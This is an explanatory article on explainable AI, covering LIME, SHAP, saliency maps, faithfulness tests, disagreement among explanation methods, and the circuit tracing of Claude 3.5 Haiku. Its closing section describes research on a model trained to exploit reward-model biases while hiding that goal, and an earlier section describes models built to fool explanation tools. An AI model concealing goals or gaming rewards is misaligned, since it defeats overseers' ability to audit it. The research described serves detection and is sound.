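# Explaining an AI black box or leaving it closed: two approaches in explainable AI

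## What a black box is and two ways to help its users

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. It starts from the problem of the *black box*, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because they are secret or too complex. A bank's credit model or a program that reads X-rays may be a black box. There are two ways to help someone who has to act on such a system's output. One is to explain how the system reached the output. The other is to leave the system closed and provide simpler information, such as a confidence score, a record of past performance or a source to check.

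Many of today's black boxes are neural networks, which are opaque even to their makers. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input is turned into numbers and passed through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The makers choose the number of layers, the training data and the measure of error, but a training procedure sets the weights. It starts with random weights, sometimes billions of them, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The makers end up with a complete list of weights but no explanation of what each one means. They can't look up a rule about missed payments, because nobody wrote one. Any influence missed payments have is spread over many weights that also affect how the network uses other information. The University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence*,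 a course page for 2026–27, still describes such networks as "notoriously complex and opaque".

Secrecy is a different problem. If a lender scores applicants with a ten-line points table and doesn't publish it, the table is a black box to the applicants but not to the lender. Publishing the table would fix this, but publishing a neural network's weights would barely help readers understand it. Complexity doesn't always make a system opaque, either. A tax program may have a hundred thousand lines of code, but somebody wrote each line to carry out some provision, and a patient accountant can trace a single bill back through the few dozen lines that produced it. A neural network is harder to understand because it doesn't divide into parts that mean something on their own.

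### One refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's neural network estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The average applicant gets 0.20, but one gets 0.70. The lender refuses anyone above 0.50, so a loan officer is about to refuse her.

A *process explanation* is an account of how a model got from its input to its output, in whole or in part. Here it might divide up the difference between 0.20 and 0.70 by saying that her missed payments added 0.35 and her debts, which are high for her income, added 0.15. (The difference equals the cut-off of 0.50 only by coincidence.) Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a total, are a popular way of getting such numbers. They are an example of a *post-hoc explanation*, one computed after the model has been trained, usually by a separate method. Because the explanation is separate from the model,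 it may not match what the model actually computed, and the degree to which it does is called its *faithfulness*. The two contributions above add up to 0.50, but they would still be unfaithful if most of the applicant's estimate came from her postcode.

A *cue* is information that helps a user judge an output without describing how the model produced it. For example, the officer might learn that about 70% of past applicants with estimates near 0.70 did default, without learning how missed payments or debts affected this applicant's estimate. That would be evidence of good *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The 0.70 is itself a cue if the officer's screen would otherwise show only the word "refuse". A *prediction set* is also a cue. It is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The only possible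 answers here are "repays" and "defaults", and a 90% list for this applicant could well contain both, which would show the officer that the outcome is uncertain.

The same cue can be worded in quite different ways. The lecture slides *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Stumpf, 2025) show one confidence level as a decimal (0.67341), as a split of 67% accept and 33% reject, and as a statement that acceptance is a little more likely. An officer could easily react differently to the three.

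How much a user needs either kind of help depends partly on *verifiability*, which is how easily the user can check that an output is correct with the information at hand. Verifiability is low in the loan case because nobody can check now whether the applicant will default next year, though the officer can check inputs, such as whether the missed payments are really hers. It is high when a chatbot answers a question about a tax deadline and links to the tax office's own page. The user can check the answer in a minute and has little use for an explanation of how the chatbot produced it.

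The lender's third option is to replace the black box with an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, such as a points table that the officer adds up by hand. There is a separate dispute about whether this reduces accuracy.

### From MYCIN to the needs of users

Long before neural networks became common, researchers wanted their programs to give reasons. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It used if-then rules that its builders had drawn from experts. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (with a weight of 0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

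*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, reproduces part of a consultation with the program MYCIN. The fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is using. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY goes up one level and shows the purpose of finding the family, which is to identify the organism. The command HOW goes down a level instead. It shows the rule and the weights behind the claim that the organism is facultative. For the gram stain, it shows "You said so" and the number of the question that the physician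 had answered.

MYCIN could do this because of how it was built. Its rules used a library of 60 elementary functions, each with a template for turning it into English. During the consultation, the program recorded a tree of goals, with the rules that had succeeded or failed under each. An explanation was a translation of the rule the program had used, so there was little doubt that it was faithful. A neural network can't be explained this way because it has no such rules to translate.

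MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter by members of the project. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help him find errors. The group then saw that an English version would give a physician a partial justification for the question on the screen. Almost ten years later, 200 physicians in a formal survey ranked high-quality explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. The survey measured what physicians said they would accept, not whether explanations improved their diagnoses. The chapter lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons for wanting explanations. Persuasion fits awkwardly with the others, because a good-looking explanation can also persuade a physician of a wrong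 conclusion.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but they often did not help the people who asked for them. The rules left out the medical mechanism that connected a premise to its conclusion. This was a problem mostly for students, who did not already know the rules and so needed more than a reminder of them. The program also did not keep track of the conversation, and the project's members found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had been discussed earlier.

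By the 2010s the most successful AI systems were learned from data and no longer had readable rules. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha give the programme's definition of explainable AI: systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how they will behave in future. Only the first of these abilities plainly calls for a process explanation. The programme's list of questions that users should be able to answer is similarly mixed. "Why did you do that?" is about process, but a good track record, broken down by type of case, would largely answer "When can I trust you?"

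DARPA pursued three strategies. Some teams altered neural networks so that they would learn features people could recognise, or added a component that generates explanations. Some trained interpretable models, the third option from the loan case. Others left the model alone, varied its inputs, watched the outputs and inferred an approximate explanation. The plan for the first experiments had users work with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system that offered none. None of these four conditions gave users a well-made cue in place of an explanation, and much of the later argument in the field is about that missing condition.

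Gunning and Aha already insisted that the effectiveness of an explanation has to be measured on people, by its effect on their understanding, performance and trust. *XML Preliminaries*, a set of course slides, dates the entry of social science into the field to about 2017, and Miller, in *Explainable AI*, a talk, urged researchers to draw on philosophy and psychology and to evaluate their methods on people, not just on technology. Different users also want different things from an explanation. Stumpf separates lay users such as loan applicants from decision-makers such as loan officers, and both from regulators and developers. A refused applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, while a loan officer wants to know whether to override the model.

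### Borderline cases and unsettled names

Some kinds of help are hard to classify. A workable test is to treat information as a process explanation if it makes a claim about the model's computation that could be false even when the output is right, and as a cue otherwise. A process explanation has to be judged on how faithfully it describes that computation.

Suppose the officer sees three past applicants who resemble the present one, two of whom defaulted. If a clerk or a search tool picked them because their incomes and ages are close to the present applicant's, they are a cue. They are evidence about whether she will repay, but not about the network. Stumpf's slides describe another way of picking examples, by identifying the training cases responsible for a given prediction. Showing three applicants chosen this way makes a claim about where the 0.70 came from, so they are a partial process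 explanation. The officer may see the same three names either way, so it would matter a great deal that the display makes clear how they were chosen.

Fluent reasons written without access to the model's workings are harder to classify. Gunning and Aha mention training a second network, much like an image-captioning program, to generate explanations without explicitly identifying what the features inside the first network mean. Suppose the lender does something cruder and gives a chatbot the application form and the word "refused". The chatbot writes that the applicant's income is irregular. That is a cue, and perhaps a useful one, when offered to the officer as a consideration to weigh. But if the lender sends it to the applicant as the reason for her refusal, it becomes a process explanation, and quite possibly a false one. She could spend a year steadying her income and get 0.70 again.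 Stumpf raises a related doubt about the reasoning chatbots write for their own answers, asking whether the written steps are what is really going on.

"Process explanation" and "cue" are labels of convenience, because the literature has no settled names for the two approaches or settled definitions for more basic terms. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) find no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. They tie "interpretability" to how a model made a decision and "explainability" to why. Stumpf (2025) uses "explainability" for a system's ability to explain and "interpretability" for a user's ability to form a working mental picture of the system. Paterakis and colleagues also count model quality as one of the things to explain, and say that people dealing with a suspected fraud need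 to know both the factors behind the flag and the confidence of the prediction. In that usage, a calibration figure is part of an explanation, so the term no longer separates the two approaches.

The word "process" can also confuse readers of British guidance. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) and The Alan Turing Institute (a research institute), distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations. It has been under review since a new data law of June 2025. Process-based explanations give information on the governance of a system across its design and deployment, according to a summary by the legal news service Out-Law News. Outcome-based explanations clarify a specific decision and, in The Alan Turing Institute's wording, include the reasoning behind a particular output. So the division of the applicant's 0.50 into missed payments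 and debts counts as outcome-based under the guidance, even though it describes the model's process.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether process explanations accurately describe the model. Sceptics see a post-hoc explanation as an approximation of another approximation, with nothing in it to show where it is wrong. Defenders can reply that a rough explanation is often enough to reveal a serious fault, such as a credit model that relies on postcodes.

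Similarly, cues need to be accurate. If only 40% of the applicants scored at 0.70 default, the number misleads the officers who read it. Scores that were well calibrated in good years may not be in a recession, and scores that are accurate for applicants overall may be far off for the young or the self-employed.

Even a faithful explanation or an accurate cue may not help people make better decisions. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following it when it is wrong, as when the officer accepts the model's mistaken prediction and refuses someone who would have repaid. A more demanding standard is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. If the officer is right about 80 applicants in 100 and the model about 85, the pair must be right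 about more than 85. Otherwise, the lender would do at least as well by letting the model decide alone.

Early evidence is mixed. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports a study with the company Feedzai in which professional fraud analysts judged real past online purchases. None of the three popular explanation methods tested improved the analysts' decisions over the model's prediction alone. Stumpf reports a better result from 77 participants who were teaching a program to sort messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Those who saw explanations and could correct the program's features reached an accuracy score of 0.85 after adjustments to 47 messages. Those who could only label messages reached 0.77 after labelling 182. Because the first group had both explanations and the ability to act on them, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.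 Its participants were also correcting a model, while the fraud analysts were deciding cases.

The remaining dispute would continue whatever such an experiment found. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* separates arguments based on the needs of decision-makers from arguments based on the recipients of high-stakes decisions and on the decisions themselves. Most of what an experiment on loan officers can measure concerns the needs of decision-makers. Suppose the lender's model is perfectly calibrated and no explanation has ever improved an officer's judgement. Three in ten of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.70 would still have repaid, and the woman who has just been refused may be one of them. The officers' accuracy does not settle the moral and legal question of whether the lender owes her a reason.

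## Explaining a black box after it has been trained

A lender can give the officer and the refused applicant a reason without changing its model. It can run a separate program on the trained network to explain where the 0.70 came from, and the network stays as accurate as it was when the lender chose it. Many of these programs need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would also work on the next model the lender buys.

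Explanations can also expose faults that a good test score hides. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a program to sort newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It sorted 94% of the test posts correctly, but explanations of individual decisions showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such words and trained a second version, which got only 88.6% of the test posts right. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original program scored 57.3% and the second version 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test score alone would have picked the worse program.

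In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students its predictions for ten other photographs. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice. It measured trust, not whether anyone made better decisions.

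The philosophers Páez and Fleisher defend post-hoc methods against the objection that a simplified account of a network is, strictly speaking, false. They reply that scientists learn a great deal from accounts that are strictly false. Knoks and Raleigh (2022) summarise both views in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Páez concedes that a genuine explanation has to be true, so he thinks post-hoc methods don't explain networks but can still give understanding. An engineer who analyses a collapsed bridge with Newton's physics understands the collapse, even though Newton's physics is only an approximation. Fleisher concedes less. On his account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. Idealised scientific models supply such patterns while leaving a lot out, and he thinks some post-hoc methods do the same for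 networks. He sees no reason in principle to reject them for being imperfect.

Durán, another philosopher in the survey, compares typical post-hoc explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which gave an account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards but no real knowledge of the cause. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Páez and Fleisher on the principle but point out a difference from ordinary science. People who build a simplified model of an economy choose what to leave out, so they have a fair idea of when the omissions will matter, but nobody has that kind of independent knowledge of a neural network. If this is right, the defence works for a particular method only as far as its users know what it leaves out and can tell when that matters.

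### How the main methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and used in the experiments above. It fits a simple model around one case. The program first describes the case in terms a person can read, such as the words in a message or the patches that make up a photograph. It makes thousands of variations by deleting words or greying out patches at random, and it runs the black box on each one. Variations close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. The program then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the black box's outputs, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

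L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L is the error g makes in imitating f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

LIME leaves out whatever a short weighted sum can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro. No list of patches could explain this, because the colour is in all of them. The black box may also be too irregular for a weighted sum to fit, even near the case being explained. LIME can estimate how well the sum fits and show the user that estimate, which partly answers Knoks and Raleigh's worry. Because the variations are random, a second run may give somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues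 consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME that its users should not overlook.

Shapley values divide up the difference between the average output and the output for one case. The division given earlier for the refused applicant (0.35 for missed payments and 0.15 for debts) was assumed. As a worked example, suppose the lender's network uses three yes-or-no features: high debt (D), short job tenure (T) and a missed payment (M). The features are independent, each applies to a quarter of applicants, and the refused applicant has all three. The table shows the network's average output when some of her features are fixed and the others vary as they do among all applicants.

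| Features fixed | None | D | T | M | D, T | D, M | T, M | D, T, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The Shapley method fixes her features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the average. The missed payment gets 0.20 if it comes first, moving the average from 0.20 to 0.40, but 0.30 if it comes after high debt, moving the average from 0.30 to 0.60. The credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

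| Order | High debt | Short tenure | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, T, M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D, M, T | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| T, D, M | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| T, M, D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| M, D, T | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| M, T, D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.175** | **0.075** | **0.25** |

The three averages add up to 0.50, which is exactly the gap between 0.20 and 0.70. For n features, the general formula for the share of feature i is

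φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features and v is the average output with that set fixed. For high debt this gives ⅓(0.10) + ⅙(0.15) + ⅙(0.20) + ⅓(0.25) = 0.175, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values as a common measure for explaining models. They proved that this is the only way of assigning each feature a share that has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for SHAP if these are the properties that matter to the explanation's reader.

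Real models require shortcuts in the calculation, because three features need eight averages but thirty would need more than a billion. The KernelSHAP variant therefore estimates the shares by fitting a weighted sum to variations of the case, as LIME does. It weights those variations by a rule that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. SHAP programs also commonly treat the features as independent. This is harmless in the loan example, which assumes they are independent, but with real applicants it can mean running the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for 25 years.

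Shapley values don't show how features work together. The missed payment contributes 0.20 when features are added in some orders and 0.30 in others, but the explanation gives only the average, 0.25.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Some can be worked out from the averages in the first table. Applicants with high debt and short tenure get an average output of 0.40. A quarter of them also have a missed payment and get 0.70, so the other three quarters must get 0.30, because 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. Without the missed payment, the refused applicant would therefore have got 0.30 and been approved, since the cut-off is 0.50. By the same reasoning, the applicant would also have been approved without the high debt, with an output of about 0.37, but still refused without the short tenure, with about 0.57.

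So two different counterfactuals lead to approval, and both are true. Anyone with access to the model can easily check each one by entering the changed application and reading the output. But a single counterfactual leaves out the others. If the lender mentions only the missed payment, the applicant won't learn that lower debt would also have been enough. A true counterfactual also may not be useful to her as advice. Paterakis and colleagues write that when an engineer gives decision-makers a ranking of influential features, one of the questions they ask is how a prediction would change under a feasible intervention.

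Shapley values are a poor guide to that question even here, where they are exactly right. High debt has a value of 0.175. An officer might subtract this from 0.70, get 0.525 and conclude that the applicant would have been over the cut-off even with low debt. In fact the network would have given her 0.37. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant rather than with herself with low debt, and the officer can't tell this from the number alone.

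Saliency maps explain a network's output for an image by colouring each pixel according to how much it mattered, so that a doctor can see whether a diagnosis depended on the lung or on a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Calculating it requires access to the network's weights. When a network is already almost certain that a photograph shows a bird, small changes to the bird hardly affect the output, so the bird can look unimportant. Integrated Gradients deals with this problem by fading the photograph in from a blank image and adding up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad reduces speckle by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient and produces crisp, attractive maps. GradCAM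 uses the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the image for patterns) and highlights broad regions. All of these maps show where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

These methods can't be checked against the true explanation of a large network, because nobody has it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models simple enough to read. Each model used at most ten words of any product review to decide whether the review was positive, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but simple models have the least need for it. For complex models, researchers have had to use indirect tests. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly concern image networks and models of tabular data.

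In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network ought to change. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. The positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map soon lost all correlation with the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several layers had been randomized, and a person could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

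The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. An edge detector's outline of a bird looks like an explanation of why a network classified the picture as a bird, but the outline would be the same if the network had classified it as a bus.

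Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the test images may be at fault. When an image shows a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network may well respond to it too, so two similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network. They made new images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they argue that the test, done properly, is too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

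*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites research that also ran sanity checks on numerical scores for faithfulness and found the scores unreliable. Plain gradients have passed a necessary test, and so has guided backpropagation on some tasks, but passing it does not establish that their maps are right.

### When the methods disagree

Another indirect test is whether different methods explain the same output in the same way. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets.

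The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, the researchers compared each method's ranking of the 11 most important words. Most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement also tended to be greater for neural networks than for simpler models, and on data with more features. This is a problem for users, who turn to these methods mainly for large and complicated models.

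Defenders can say that the methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose LIME is run on the loan example with a neighbourhood so narrow that it contains only the refused applicant and the three hypothetical applicants who each differ from her in one feature. Its weights would be 0.40 for the missed payment, 0.33 for high debt and 0.13 for short tenure, the same as the drops in output that the counterfactuals gave. The Shapley values for these features were 0.25, 0.175 and 0.075. Both sets of numbers are correct, and here they rank the features in the same order.

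Nearly all the data scientists (24 of 25) said that the values from different methods aren't directly comparable. They were concerned when methods disagreed about which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. Methods can legitimately differ even on direction if they compare the applicant with different people, but then the loan officer has to know which comparison each method makes. In a follow-up study with about two dozen researchers and practitioners, 86% of the answers about how to settle such disagreements were either arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

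*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, to a degree the developer sets. This would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Explanations made to mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person's data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest lender could exploit this by using a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the artificial cases, which determine the explanation. They used real datasets on reoffending, crime and credit to build models that decided purely by race or sex, and disguised them this way. In most of the test cases, the sensitive feature was no longer at the top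 of the explanation. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

An explanation can also mislead when the model isn't designed to hide how it works. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), 47 law students picked race and gender as the features that a model for bail decisions should most avoid. The researchers built a model that used both, then wrote three simpler sets of rules to explain it, each matching the model's answers in 97% to 99% of test cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

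| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentions race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation that leaves out all of these | 70% |
| An explanation that mentions criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

Criminal history here means past jail time and past failures to appear in court, the two features the students most wanted the model to use. Each group had only about ten students, so one answer changes a figure by roughly ten percentage points, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far larger. The students had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

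The misleading rules worked because other features can together stand in for race and gender. An explanation can therefore match nearly all of a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produces them. A developer who reports that an explanation "agrees with the model 98% of the time" has measured only the match between outputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees weaknesses like this as a reason to use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

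In both experiments, somebody set out to deceive. A lender's engineers looking for faults in their own network face no such opponent, so explanations like the ones that exposed the newsgroup program remain useful to them. The danger is greater for a regulator or an applicant who has to take the lender's explanation on trust. Correlated features could also produce a misleading explanation by accident, and a high rate of agreement between the explanation and the model would not reveal it. More access to the model helps. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the bail model with an interactive tool, which could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races, only one of them trusted the model.

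### What feature attributions cannot show

Explanation methods also have mathematical limits, which apply even when everyone is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that score each feature and have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as a reason to rely on these methods.

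The theorem concerns a user who has to decide which of two claims about a model is true, such as whether increasing a certain feature would raise or lower the output. The user may apply any rule to the attribution numbers, but the rule has to work for every model that fits either claim. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

A model with only one feature shows why. Suppose it estimates default risk from total debt, its average estimate is 0.20, and its estimate for a borrower who owes 30,000 is 0.70. Because debt is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.50. This is true whether the estimate rises steadily with debt or peaks at 29,000 and is already falling at 30,000. In the second case, paying off a small part of the debt would raise the borrower's estimated risk, but she can't tell from the attribution which case applies.

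The theorem applies only when features take more than a few distinct values, so it doesn't cover the loan network with its three yes-or-no features. The range of possible models must also include flexible ones, such as neural networks. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, which weakens the possible defense that a guarantee covering every possible model is a lot to ask of any method.

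A better reply is that SHAP was never presented as a way to predict the effects of changes. It divides up the difference between a model's output and its average output, and it does that correctly. But people do use it to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. The loan counterfactuals came from the same idea. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer direct questions about what would change the output to general scores of importance, but not a reason to abandon post-hoc explanation as a whole.

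*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. Unlike the paper by Bilodeau and colleagues, it also has a positive result, that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. A lender could apply this by reporting one importance score for income and debt combined when the two nearly always move together.

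In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine how the ranking of features by importance across all cases changes when a developer retrains the same kind of model on the same data from a different random starting point. Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 rounds of training, SHAP might rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The researchers report such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets and think the true share is probably higher because their survey could easily miss milder cases.

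Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it places every feature above or below every other. The proof takes four lines, given the assumption that equally good models can rank the features in opposite orders. A computer has checked this proof and many of their other results, though not all of them. The check guarantees that the checked conclusions follow from the assumptions, but experiments must test whether real models satisfy those assumptions. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more separately trained models and reporting a tie between features that the average can't separate. They say this reduces reversals to below 1%.

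They also say that SHAP calculates the right values for each model, and that their result is not a criticism of it. When the ranking changes after retraining, the new model may really be using the features differently. An unstable ranking can therefore still accurately describe the network that refused the applicant. But it can't support the general claim that income matters more than debt in predicting default, and it may be out of date as soon as the lender retrains the network. Averaging over 25 models gives a steadier answer to the general question, but only one of those models was used to refuse her.

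## Explaining large language models from their internals and written reasoning

LIME and SHAP trace an output back to parts of the input and leave out everything in between. This gap is bigger for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with billions of calculations for each. Suppose a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and it recommends refusing the loan. A score for each word would show little about how the chatbot combined them. One way to get a fuller account is *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to trace the calculations inside the network. Another is to read the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer.

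### Features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The neurons behind these numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that each match one concept, such as Texas. A *circuit* is a set of features that affect one another and together carry out a task.

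Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They labelled features by reading passages that activated them. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph whose arrows show how strongly each active feature affects other features and the final output. The substitute never matches Claude exactly, so the graph also contains uninterpretable error terms that make up the difference.

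One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also has arrows that go directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed features in Claude itself and observed the effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. They then analysed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California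 features, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap would not have produced "Sacramento".

The method can also detect things that a model's replies leave out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases. A feature representing them was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. An auditor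 who didn't know what to look for would have a much harder job.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

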